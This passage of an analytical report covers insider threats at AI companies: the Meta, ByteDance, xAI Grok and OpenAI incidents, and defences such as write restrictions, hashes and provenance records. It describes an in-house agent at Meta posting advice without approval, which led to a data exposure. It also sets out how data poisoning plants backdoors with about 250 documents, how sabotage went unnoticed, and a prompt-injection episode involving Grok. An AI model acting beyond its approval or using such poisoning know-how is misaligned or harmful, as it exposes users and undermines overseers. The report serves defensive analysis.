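Three months earlier, Meta had a different kind of data exposure involving an AI agent. According to Futurism, which drew on The Information and The Verge, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could open large amounts of sensitive company and user data that they weren't authorised to see.

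Meta rated the incident SEV 1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said "no user data was mishandled" and attributed it to human error. The agent had only answered a question, a footer on its reply identified it as a bot, and the engineer who acted on the reply could have checked it first.

That account may be true, and it is fair to expect engineers to check advice before they change who can open users' data. But it leaves out that the agent posted without approval, which was a failure of the tool or of the limits on it. Human error also doesn't explain why one person's wrong step was enough to open the data. Two-person approval might have prevented this if the second person knew the system well enough to see the mistake, but Futurism does not report whether Meta required such approval. A malicious engineer could have made the same change on purpose and blamed the bot.

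Meta's March claim that "no user data was mishandled" is stronger than its June claim of "no indication", because Meta could be sure of it only if it knew what every engineer with temporary access had done. Meta could feasibly have known this for a period of under two hours, so the March claim may rest on better evidence, but Meta didn't publish the evidence for either claim.

### What accidents reveal about confidentiality and response

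Confidentiality rules do little to stop a researcher who does not realise that a folder is open to the whole company, or an engineer who trusts a bad answer. But such accidents do show whether other staff follow the rules when they come across data they shouldn't see. Meta could use its logs to calculate what share of the people who opened the tables without a work reason reported the problem. A low share would suggest that the rules have little effect on behaviour.

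Accidents are also good tests of incident response, because nobody is trying to hide evidence. Meta responded poorly in June. Its first fix failed, which suggests that nobody tested it properly, for instance by signing in as an ordinary employee from an unrelated team and trying to open the tables. A timed drill could have exposed that weakness without putting real records at risk. Straight Arrow, citing WIRED, reports that Meta marked the incident as closed within days, while its spokesperson was still telling reporters that the company was investigating. "Closed" may have meant only that employees could no longer open the tables.

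The March exposure was much shorter than the June one, yet Meta rated it more severe. That makes sense if Meta gives more weight to users' data than to employees' data or to the length of an exposure. The ratings are the company's own judgement, and outsiders cannot use them to compare harm across incidents.

Kasriel said that Meta would restart MCI only when confident that its data protection controls were effective, and that it had already gathered enough data to judge the tool's long-term value. Bosworth said the programme also struggled because it collected too much of the same thing, and models learn more from variety. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), MCI was still suspended in September, and participation would be optional if it came back. Meta had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had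 trained any model on them. If it had trained one, closing the tables would not remove their contents from that model.

The pause makes it hard to tell whether Meta has fixed the underlying problem. While MCI is off, Meta is not collecting new recordings that a researcher could misplace, so a period without incidents is weak evidence that the controls work. Meta could get better evidence before a restart by putting harmless dummy records in the protected store, having a researcher copy them to an open location, and timing how long the company takes to notice.

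## Tampering with training in the ByteDance case and in experiments

Unlike the Ring staff who read private records and harmed the people in them, staff who change data or code can harm everyone who later uses the resulting model. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of tampering with his colleagues' training runs. As of mid-October 2026, he and his former colleagues still disagreed about how much he did, and an appeal court had not ruled.

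### What ByteDance alleges

Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University, joined ByteDance as an intern in 2021 and did research on image generation in its commercial technology team. In an internal notice of 5 November 2024, ByteDance alleged that he had written and altered code in June and July of that year to attack a research project's training runs. It said he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources, which in this kind of work mostly means graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train models. ByteDance had dismissed him in August. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company also notified his university and two Chinese business-integrity alliances.

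The company then sued him in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. According to TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A company insider told the financial news service Yicai that Tian had repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and complained to the police that he had been defamed. The insider said ByteDance sued because Tian did not grasp how serious the incident was.

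ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* traces a much bigger version of the story to messages in several WeChat groups on 18 October 2024. The messages claimed that the hacked code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and might have cost tens of millions of dollars. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated". ByteDance said in a public statement, which Futurism quotes in English, that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with one research project and had not affected commercial projects or its large models.

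That denial served ByteDance's interests, and outsiders cannot check it. The lawsuit lends it some support, because ByteDance asked for far less than tens of millions of dollars, and a company suing for its losses has little reason to understate them. However, ByteDance may have claimed only the losses it thought it could prove.

### Three versions of the same months

Tian now admits to part of it, though he rejects the word "poisoning". On a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he said that a fellow intern had been taking colleagues' computing time and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had done nothing about it. So he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze that intern's jobs. He called this "simple justice" but conceded that he had answered violence with violence.

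Former colleagues published a long statement of their own within 13 hours. 凤凰网's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, compares it with Tian's version and with ByteDance's notice:

| | Tian | ByteDance's notice | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | About ten days | June and July 2024 | March to the end of July 2024 |
| What he did | Stopped or froze programs by hand, about five times | Wrote and altered code to attack training runs | Altered shared training software and a shared model file |
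| Whom it affected | One intern | One research project | Two projects, LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |
| Why | To protect colleagues | Dissatisfaction with the sharing of resources | His own project was short of GPUs |

*田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a sharply critical article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), says five named colleagues were behind the statement, while another report counted three. No court has ruled on their claims. As Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) notes, the statement is one side's account, and Tian had not publicly responded to its details when the article appeared.

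If the colleagues' account is right, it casts doubt on Tian's motive. The first project to suffer, LlamaGen, used fewer than 100 GPUs, so it was hardly hogging the team's computing, and the failures they describe left chips idle instead of freeing them for other people. But both objections rest on the disputed claim that he did more than stop one person's jobs. Tian's credibility also suffers because he now denies ever having blamed anyone else, which contradicts what the insider told Yicai in 2024.

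The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling and is cited in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it is unclear whether he loses the wages on top of that sum. The court rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology, and ByteDance appealed, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

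The court has not published its judgment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judges thought Tian had done little damage or that ByteDance had failed to prove how much. Proving the damage would have been hard, because a company claiming for wasted computing has to show which failed runs an insider caused and which would have failed anyway. That requires the same records as scope reconstruction.

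### Why the team looked for a fault instead of a culprit

The colleagues say Goku's training at first stopped every day or two, and later could not run for more than two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. Tian was in the group chat where they discussed possible causes, and he joined some of their meetings. The colleagues believe he used what he learned there to stay ahead of their search for the cause.

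They say they never imagined that someone in the meetings was responsible. Large training runs fail constantly, so a technical cause was the natural guess. Huxiu's critical article cites Meta's figures for its 2024 model Llama 3, whose training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 800 GPUs would stop about once every two and a half days. Goku ran on several hundred GPUs, so its early interruptions were close to normal, but by the end it was failing more than 20 times as often as this estimate predicts. The comparison is rough, since a new system usually fails more often than a settled one, but a team that tracked its normal failure rate could have asked much sooner whether somebody was interfering.

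On 30 July 2024 a team member found altered code in the software installed on one machine. The machine's log-in records listed only its owner and Tian, who told his leader that he had wanted to study the code. The team let the matter rest that day, but the next day another colleague found scripts in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training. The log-in records linked Tian to the machine as soon as somebody read them, but nobody had a reason to read them until a team member came across the altered code by chance. They also showed only who had logged in and when, not what they changed, which may be one reason the dispute over five incidents or five months has lasted so long.

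Cruder damage is noticed faster. In September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang at another Beijing company used a password that still worked to log in to a group of servers his department had given up. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that he deleted 89 terabytes of another department's files, including years of training material. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space to run an outside acquaintance's model. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, and a court later sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. Martin and Mercer call this kind of leftover access privilege creep, and cancelling the old password would have cost the company almost nothing.

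### Disrupting a run and poisoning a model

All three versions of the ByteDance case describe disruption, which wastes computing and people's time. The team eventually knows that something is wrong because runs stop or results are bad. Finding a clean copy of everything and starting again is a tedious but clear remedy.

A person who poisons the training data wants the run to finish, so that the model passes its usual tests and the company releases it. The harmful behaviour appears only later, perhaps only when someone types a particular phrase. Engineers call this hidden response a backdoor and the phrase its trigger.

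One of the colleagues' allegations is near the border between the two. They say LlamaGen's trouble came from a shared model file that Tian had corrupted without changing its overall numerical size. The run did not crash. But unlike a well-made backdoor, the corruption gave people a reason to search for a fault, because LlamaGen kept producing bad images. Its lead researcher spent weeks looking for the cause.

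A count of recorded incidents is therefore much less reliable for poisoning than for disruption. Staff nearly always notice disruption eventually, even if they mistake its cause.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI), the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and Anthropic set out to measure this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes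 on half and on double the usual amount of text, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They trained every version three times to allow for chance, for a total of 72 models. The documents taught the models to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its replies, which measures how improbable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the replies were visibly nonsensical.

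With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in every size of model, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. One possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

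Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data meant to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. The number of examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In those tests, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

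These findings have several limits. Gibberish is easy to measure and does limited harm, and a backdoor that gave subtly bad advice might need more or fewer examples. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. When the researchers kept training the German-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They had only three such comparisons and drew no general rule from them. They also did not study employees, only outsiders who plant text on the web or infiltrate the contractors that supply fine-tuning data.

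### What a fixed number means for one person with write access

Earlier research assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they require more poisoned data. The table compares the two assumptions, using the study's average poisoned document length of 1,680 tokens. The last row is hypothetical.

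| Training data | Documents needed at 0.1% of the data | Documents needed if the number is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | About 7,000 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | About 6 million | 250, if the pattern holds |

One employee would struggle to add 155,000 documents unnoticed. But 250 documents are only a couple of megabytes of text, which would not trigger an alarm for unusually large uploads. The number of people who can write to the data therefore matters more than how much any one of them adds, and a bigger dataset gives no protection.

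Spot checks also become less useful as datasets grow. Suppose a dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Reviewers would have to read about 720,000 to have a 50% chance.

Employees who can write to the finished dataset have another advantage over the outsiders in the study, because they can add documents after filtering. Text planted on the web reaches a model only if the company collects it and its filters let it through. However, when an employee changes the dataset, the company's systems can record which account was used.

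Screening training data for harmful content is not enough by itself. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found in small models that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Both results are reasons to record who changed the data and when, as well as checking its content.

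### Checks along the path from raw text to trained model

A company usually collects raw text, filters it, approves the result as a dataset and then trains on it with shared software. An insider might alter that software, as ByteDance's former intern allegedly did, secretly add data before the dataset is approved, or change the dataset afterwards. Companies can use five defences, but each misses some tampering.

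Many people who work on a model need to read its training data, but few need to change it. A company can make approved data and shared software read-only for ordinary accounts and let a controlled program make all the changes. ByteDance appears to have lacked this control. Tian says the other intern had administrator rights and used them to shut down colleagues' programs, while the colleagues say Tian used such rights to replace shared software. The two sides agree on little else, but in both accounts an intern could interfere with other people's work. Restricting write access removes the easiest opportunities for every kind of tampering, and if the system records refused attempts, it can also expose someone who is trying. It does not detect tampering by the few people who can still make changes, or poisoned text that the company collected in good faith.

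**Two-person approval.** The second person can judge a change only if the system displays exactly what would differ. An approver who understands training software has a good chance of spotting sabotage in a few altered lines of code. For data, approval is more useful when uploads are small. If an upload of 1,000 documents contains 250 poisoned ones, an approver who reads 20 at random will almost certainly see one. If an upload of a million contains the same 250, an approver who reads 200 at random has about a 5% chance. Both estimates assume the approver would recognise a poisoned document, which is likely for gibberish and much less likely for something subtle. Approval does not help when the two people collude or when the approver agrees without looking.

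**Fingerprints of approved files.** A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a different one. With modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file that keeps the original's hash. The check has four steps:

1. When the company approves a dataset, it calculates a hash for each file.
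2. It stores the list of hashes where people who can change the data cannot change the list.
3. Just before training, a program calculates the hashes again.
4. If any of them differs from the list, the run does not start.

This catches any alteration made between approval and the check, and it shows which file changed. It works for software and model files too. The former colleagues allege that Tian's scripts reset the dates on altered files, which would hide the changes from someone looking for recently modified files but not from a hash check. Hashes might also have shortened LlamaGen's weeks of trouble. The problem went away when the lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the shared file from Hugging Face, a public library of models, but nobody found out at the time why the old copy was bad. Comparing the two hashes would have shown at once that the files were different, though not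 who had changed one of them. A matching hash shows only that the file is the approved one, so the check misses data that was already poisoned when the company approved it and anything changed later, during the run.

For every document, the system records where it came from, which account added it, when, and which version of which program processed it. This makes documents without a source easy to spot. After an incident, the company can also list everything that a suspect's account added and every model trained on it, a reconstruction that Meta struggled with. The software should create these records automatically, since an insider who fills them in by hand can lie. The records do not reveal poisoned content in a document whose recorded source is genuine, such as a web page that an outsider had doctored.

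Similar records for models could settle other disputes. The former colleagues also allege that the image generator Tian let them try in 2024, supposedly his own project's model, was actually the public model PixArt. If ByteDance had recorded which training run produced each model that staff deployed, it could have checked this within minutes.

A company can check a dataset by having someone who had no part in the original work rebuild it from the stored raw text, repeating each recorded step with the recorded software, and compare the result with the approved version. Unlike hashes, this can reveal documents that somebody added, removed or altered during processing, before approval. The company has to keep the raw text, because web pages change and disappear. The processing also has to give the same result each time, or the comparison will turn up thousands of innocent differences.

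Rebuilding every file is expensive, but a sample may be enough. Suppose an insider has put one poisoned document in each of 250 files in a dataset of 10,000. Rebuilding 120 files chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered file. If all 250 documents are in one file, the chance falls to about 1%, so it makes sense to also choose some files that look suspicious, for example because they were changed at an unusual time or only one person handled them. A rebuild does not reveal poison in the raw text. It also does not reveal that the processing program was altered to let certain documents through, because the altered program would do the same thing again. To detect that, the checker has to rebuild the files with an earlier or independently written version of the program.

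None of the five catches poisoned text that an outsider planted in a public source if everyone handled that source properly. Finding it depends on examining the text and testing the finished model, and testers who do not know the trigger may never activate the backdoor.

These defences also produce evidence that they are operating. A company could publish the share of training runs that began with a hash check, the number of mismatches, and how many of those staff could explain. Most mismatches will have innocent causes, such as a damaged disk or a colleague's hurried correction. If a company reports no mismatches over a year of large runs, its data may be unusually clean or its check may not be working. Deliberately altering one harmless file before a run would help show whether the check works.

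## Unreviewed changes to the instructions of xAI's Grok

A company can change how a chatbot behaves by editing its system prompt, without retraining the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the chatbot's software gives the model before each conversation, and users normally don't see it. It might include the chatbot's name, the tools it can use and the requests it should refuse. The model gives these instructions priority over what the user types.

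Editing a system prompt takes far less effort and access than retraining or poisoning a model. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that a company can change a system prompt instantly by editing text. The person making the edit needs permission to change a file, but no computing power and little technical skill. Prompt edits should also be easier to control than changes to training data, because an approver can read every changed word and undo a bad edit by restoring the old text.

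In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unapproved prompt edits for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, which replies publicly to users of Musk's social network, X. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the company's *Terms of Service* (2026) use its current name, SpaceXSI.

### Two edits in three months

In February 2025, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin added that the employee had thought the change would help.

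At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that answers people on X. Grok then began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim about attacks on white farmers, in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got such a reply to a photo from a dog show. A chatbot's answers usually vary, but these replies kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the message into Grok's instructions.

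The replies seemed to have stopped by the next day. Late that evening xAI published an explanation, which VentureBeat reproduces, saying that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that somebody had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. Any controls xAI tightened after February did not stop an unapproved edit three months later, and users noticed the problem first both times.

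xAI did not publish the May instruction, explain how the person got past the review, or say what happened to those involved. The missing text matters because xAI also blamed the edit for a later reply in which Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Nobody outside the company can judge whether an instruction about South Africa would have had that effect. As *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports, Grok itself produced a supposed quotation from the instruction, but chatbots often invent such details.

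### Three remedies and what outsiders could check

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that "employees can't modify the prompt without review", and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Outsiders can verify almost nothing about the review checks, because xAI did not describe them. A written rule that edits need approval is much weaker than software that refuses unapproved edits. The software would still need an emergency route, since an engineer may have to fix a fault when nobody else is awake. A safer emergency route would alert a second person at once and restore the old prompt unless that person approved the edit within, say, an hour. Publishing an edit doesn't show whether anyone approved it beforehand. To show that the checks operate, xAI could publish monthly counts of prompt edits, uses of the emergency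 route and refused edits.

The monitoring team is easier to judge from outside, because Grok's replies on X are public. Anyone who saves the bad replies can time how long they continue and how long xAI takes to delete them. One later test came in August 2026, when users got Grok to repeat false and violent statements about Musk that they had put in their profiles. Reviewing staff edits could not have prevented this attack by outsiders. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the posts were deleted quickly, though only after screenshots had spread, and that xAI made no formal statement. The report gives no exact times, so it is weak evidence of how well the team works.

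Published prompts allow the closest check, but an outsider has to establish that the published text is the one in use. Asking the chatbot for its instructions sometimes works, as it did in February, but it can also fail for reasons that are hard to diagnose. In July 2025 a user could not get Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot, to show its prompt. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, first took this for secrecy and then thought it might be a display fault.

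### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, less than eight weeks after xAI made its promises, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* reproduces part of xAI's explanation, which said that staff had run experiments and traced the behaviour to three lines in Grok's instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI said these lines together led Grok to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

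xAI did not blame a rogue employee this time. Neumann and colleagues write that it attributed the July replies to "unauthorized changes", but that was its explanation for May.

Publishing Grok's prompts clearly failed in this case. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Two days after the episode, he had read the published files and guessed that a different line, about politically incorrect claims, was at fault. The public record had misled an expert who was using it as xAI intended. Willison blamed the manual process for updating the files and urged xAI to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

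xAI has not disclosed whether anyone reviewed the three lines, so it is unclear whether the review checks also failed. If nobody reviewed them, the promised block did not work. If somebody did, the reviewer approved instructions without knowing what they would do. Two of the three lines read like ordinary style advice, and a careful reader could easily have passed them. Testing a new prompt before release would address this second problem, for example by running it on several hundred hostile threads and comparing the replies with those from the old prompt. xAI's staff ran broadly similar experiments afterwards, so they evidently could have done so earlier.

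The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought the prompt was only part of the cause, since a small change to the instructions would not push other companies' models into Nazism. Bicking offered no test of this, but it is consistent with xAI's experiments, which identified the lines that triggered the behaviour but did not explain why the model was so easily triggered. If Bicking is right, better control of prompt edits would have reduced the damage without removing the underlying cause. Outsiders had little evidence for judging this, because xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July without the usual safety report. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it had tested the model but gave no details.

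Another problem soon appeared in Grok 4, which sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when users asked its opinion on controversial subjects. xAI said that the model had no opinion of its own and, knowing who had built it, looked for what the company or Musk might think. On 15 July xAI added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on their stated beliefs. This time anyone could read the change in the published prompt. But if xAI's explanation is right, no employee had told Grok to consult Musk's posts, and a complete record of prompt edits would not have revealed the cause.

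### Whether the published prompts stayed up to date

xAI published more than most of its rivals. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed public prompts for several versions of Grok, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Anthropic published those for its Claude apps. Researchers made use of xAI's files: *Don't Change My View* (2025) took Grok 4's prompt as the neutral baseline for an experiment on ideological bias. Such work depends on the published text being the real one.

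But the files were incomplete. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several characters that users could talk to. One set of instructions told the model to convince people that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. The Future of Life Institute's list does not include these persona prompts. If xAI had approved them, a rule against unreviewed edits would not have prevented them.

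Updates to the published prompts also became rare. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI changed the published prompt for its X bot on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. In late October, xAI's GitHub page for the files listed the last update as 2 September. By about May 2026, a tracking site, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, dated the latest change to six months earlier. The prompts in use may have stayed the same, but six months without an edit would be surprising after three in one week. The files are also templates whose blanks the software fills in, so even a current file may not contain everything the model receives.

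An experiment from that period detected a change that xAI had not documented. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream biology rejects, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92 on its website, averaging 33. Between 8 and 11 November, it gave scores from 70 to 75 there, averaging 71. Through the API, which software developers use, the same model averaged about 25 in both periods.

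In between, on 7 November, Musk had reposted a claim that xAI had updated Grok's system prompts. A prompt edit on the website would explain why the API scores did not change, but so would a switch to another model there, since Grok 4 Fast scored 70 through the API later that month. Scarso and colleagues do not know the cause, and their first two rounds were small and exploratory. Their results are good evidence that the product changed without notice, but much weaker evidence that xAI edited the prompt without publishing the change.

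Repeating fixed questions is nevertheless a practical way to check a chatbot without seeing its prompt. Suppose that 10% of its answers on some topic normally lean a certain way, and a secret edit raises the share to 30%. With about 60 answers from before the edit and 60 from after it, a tester would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. Choosing the topic is harder. A tester who covered 1,000 topics would get about 50 false alarms in each round and would have to retest those topics. The May edit was easy to notice because it affected conversations about baseball and dogs. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

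### When the person who wants the change is in charge

Nothing public shows that Musk asked for either edit. Many people wondered whether he was behind the May edit because he was born in South Africa and had been making similar claims on X, and a *Rolling Stone* writer asked Grok whether its owner was the "rogue employee". xAI has not named the person who made that edit or given a motive. Babuschkin described the February edit as an employee's own idea. Staff can try to please an owner without being asked, and review helps in those cases because a second person can point out that nobody wants the change.

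Review is much weaker when the request really comes from the owner, because reviewers check whether the company wants a change and the owner largely decides that. If Musk had openly approved the May instruction, xAI could not have called it unauthorised, but it would have affected users in the same way.

Musk steers Grok openly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists a post that invited users to supply "divisive facts" for training it. In February 2026 two former employees told The Verge that staff were frustrated by xAI's neglect of safety, according to a Greek summary on Liberal.gr, *TechCrunch*. One said Musk was trying to make Grok less restrained because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Both were anonymous and had left the company, so their accounts deserve some caution.

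A review system can still restrain a senior person somewhat. If two-person approval covers every account, the chief executive needs approval too. The log should record who asked for the change and why, and executives should not be able to alter it. An employee who objects then has a record to show a board, a regulator or a court. But a reviewer whom the boss can fire for refusing will probably approve most of what the boss requests, so the reviewer is independent only if somebody else controls their job.

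Few companies seem to have arranged this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. The index gave xAI an overall grade of F.

Publication avoids part of the problem because outside readers don't work for the owner. The owner can stop publishing, but if the company has promised to post every edit automatically, a long gap between posts is a warning. A gap is harder to interpret when updates are manual. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that xAI's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, had stopped reviewing edits four months earlier, in April 2026, without announcing it.

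xAI has also accepted a duty that does not depend on public files. It signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, explains that signatories must include the system prompt in their reports on each model. A regulator could compare that text with the chatbot's behaviour, though xAI would still be the one supplying it.

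In its June 2026 *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2026) lists insiders as a threat and system prompts as a safeguard. In the sections on safeguards, security and incidents, xAI promises least privilege, regular access reviews and a channel for employees to raise problems. Those sections don't specify who must approve a change to a system prompt or who could refuse a change that Musk wanted.

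## A hidden recorder at OpenAI and the company's response

Access limits usually protect files and systems, but people discuss some of a company's most valuable secrets aloud in meetings. In October 2026, US prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans, business deals and the company's relations with governments.

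These are allegations, and no trial has tested them. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

### The charge and the defence

Alfozan, a Saudi national with permanent residence in the US, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He faces one charge under a federal law against secretly intercepting conversations, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The indictment of 27 October does not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or of economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

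His first lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked people not to draw conclusions from his nationality. In a November filing, the defence argued that he had no covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone. His lawyers have also portrayed him as a tinkerer with no motive worse than excessive curiosity, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

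On 19 October a magistrate judge refused to release him, but on 24 November the judge allowed it on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, arguing that his Saudi connections give him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that a judge was due to hear that request on 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with the terms of his release.

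### From the first questions to the arrest

The dates below come from the complaint, later court filings and OpenAI's statements.

| Date in 2026 | What prosecutors allege | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms and calendars | No known alert |
| September | He was near the executive room on 10 days, and recorded dozens of conversations at OpenAI | Cameras elsewhere in the office filmed him; no known alert |
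| About 28 September | He plugged a recorder into the back of the room's television | The room had no camera |
| 30 September | | Staff found the recorder |
| 5 October | He looked behind the television, and left a bag containing a second recorder in a printer room | A newly installed camera filmed him; security staff searched the bag |
| 6 October | He collected the bag and reported several items stolen | |
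| 9 October | | OpenAI dismissed him on the day the FBI arrested him |

Alfozan's questions to the AI tool gave OpenAI its first chance to notice something was wrong. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he asked which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. According to Antena 3, he also asked repeatedly about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited on 9 September, he looked for internal messages about the meeting.

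When Fortune published Gioino's article, OpenAI had not answered her question about whether these prompts had alerted it. An alert on the questions alone would have been hard to act on, because people often ask where to hold meetings. The questions about Saudi visitors look more suspicious in hindsight, but he was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so he had an obvious innocent reason to ask.

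Combining the questions with his movements would have been more useful. Suppose 5,000 people work in the offices. In a given month, 1 in 100 of them asks the tool where executives meet, and 1 in 50 is near the executive room on ten or more days. An alert on the questions would flag about 50 innocent people, and one on location about 100. If the two habits are unrelated, only about one innocent person would do both. In practice, people who sit near the room would be more likely to do both, but the list would still be short enough to check. However, the company would have to track where all its staff go, and the reaction of Meta's employees has shown how unwelcome that kind of monitoring can be.

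OpenAI could also limit the tool's answers. An assistant that searches the whole company's calendars and messages should use only records that the person asking could open directly. It isn't publicly known whether the tool gave Alfozan information from records he couldn't open. If he could already open the executives' calendars, the fault was in the calendar permissions.

### A room that was off limits

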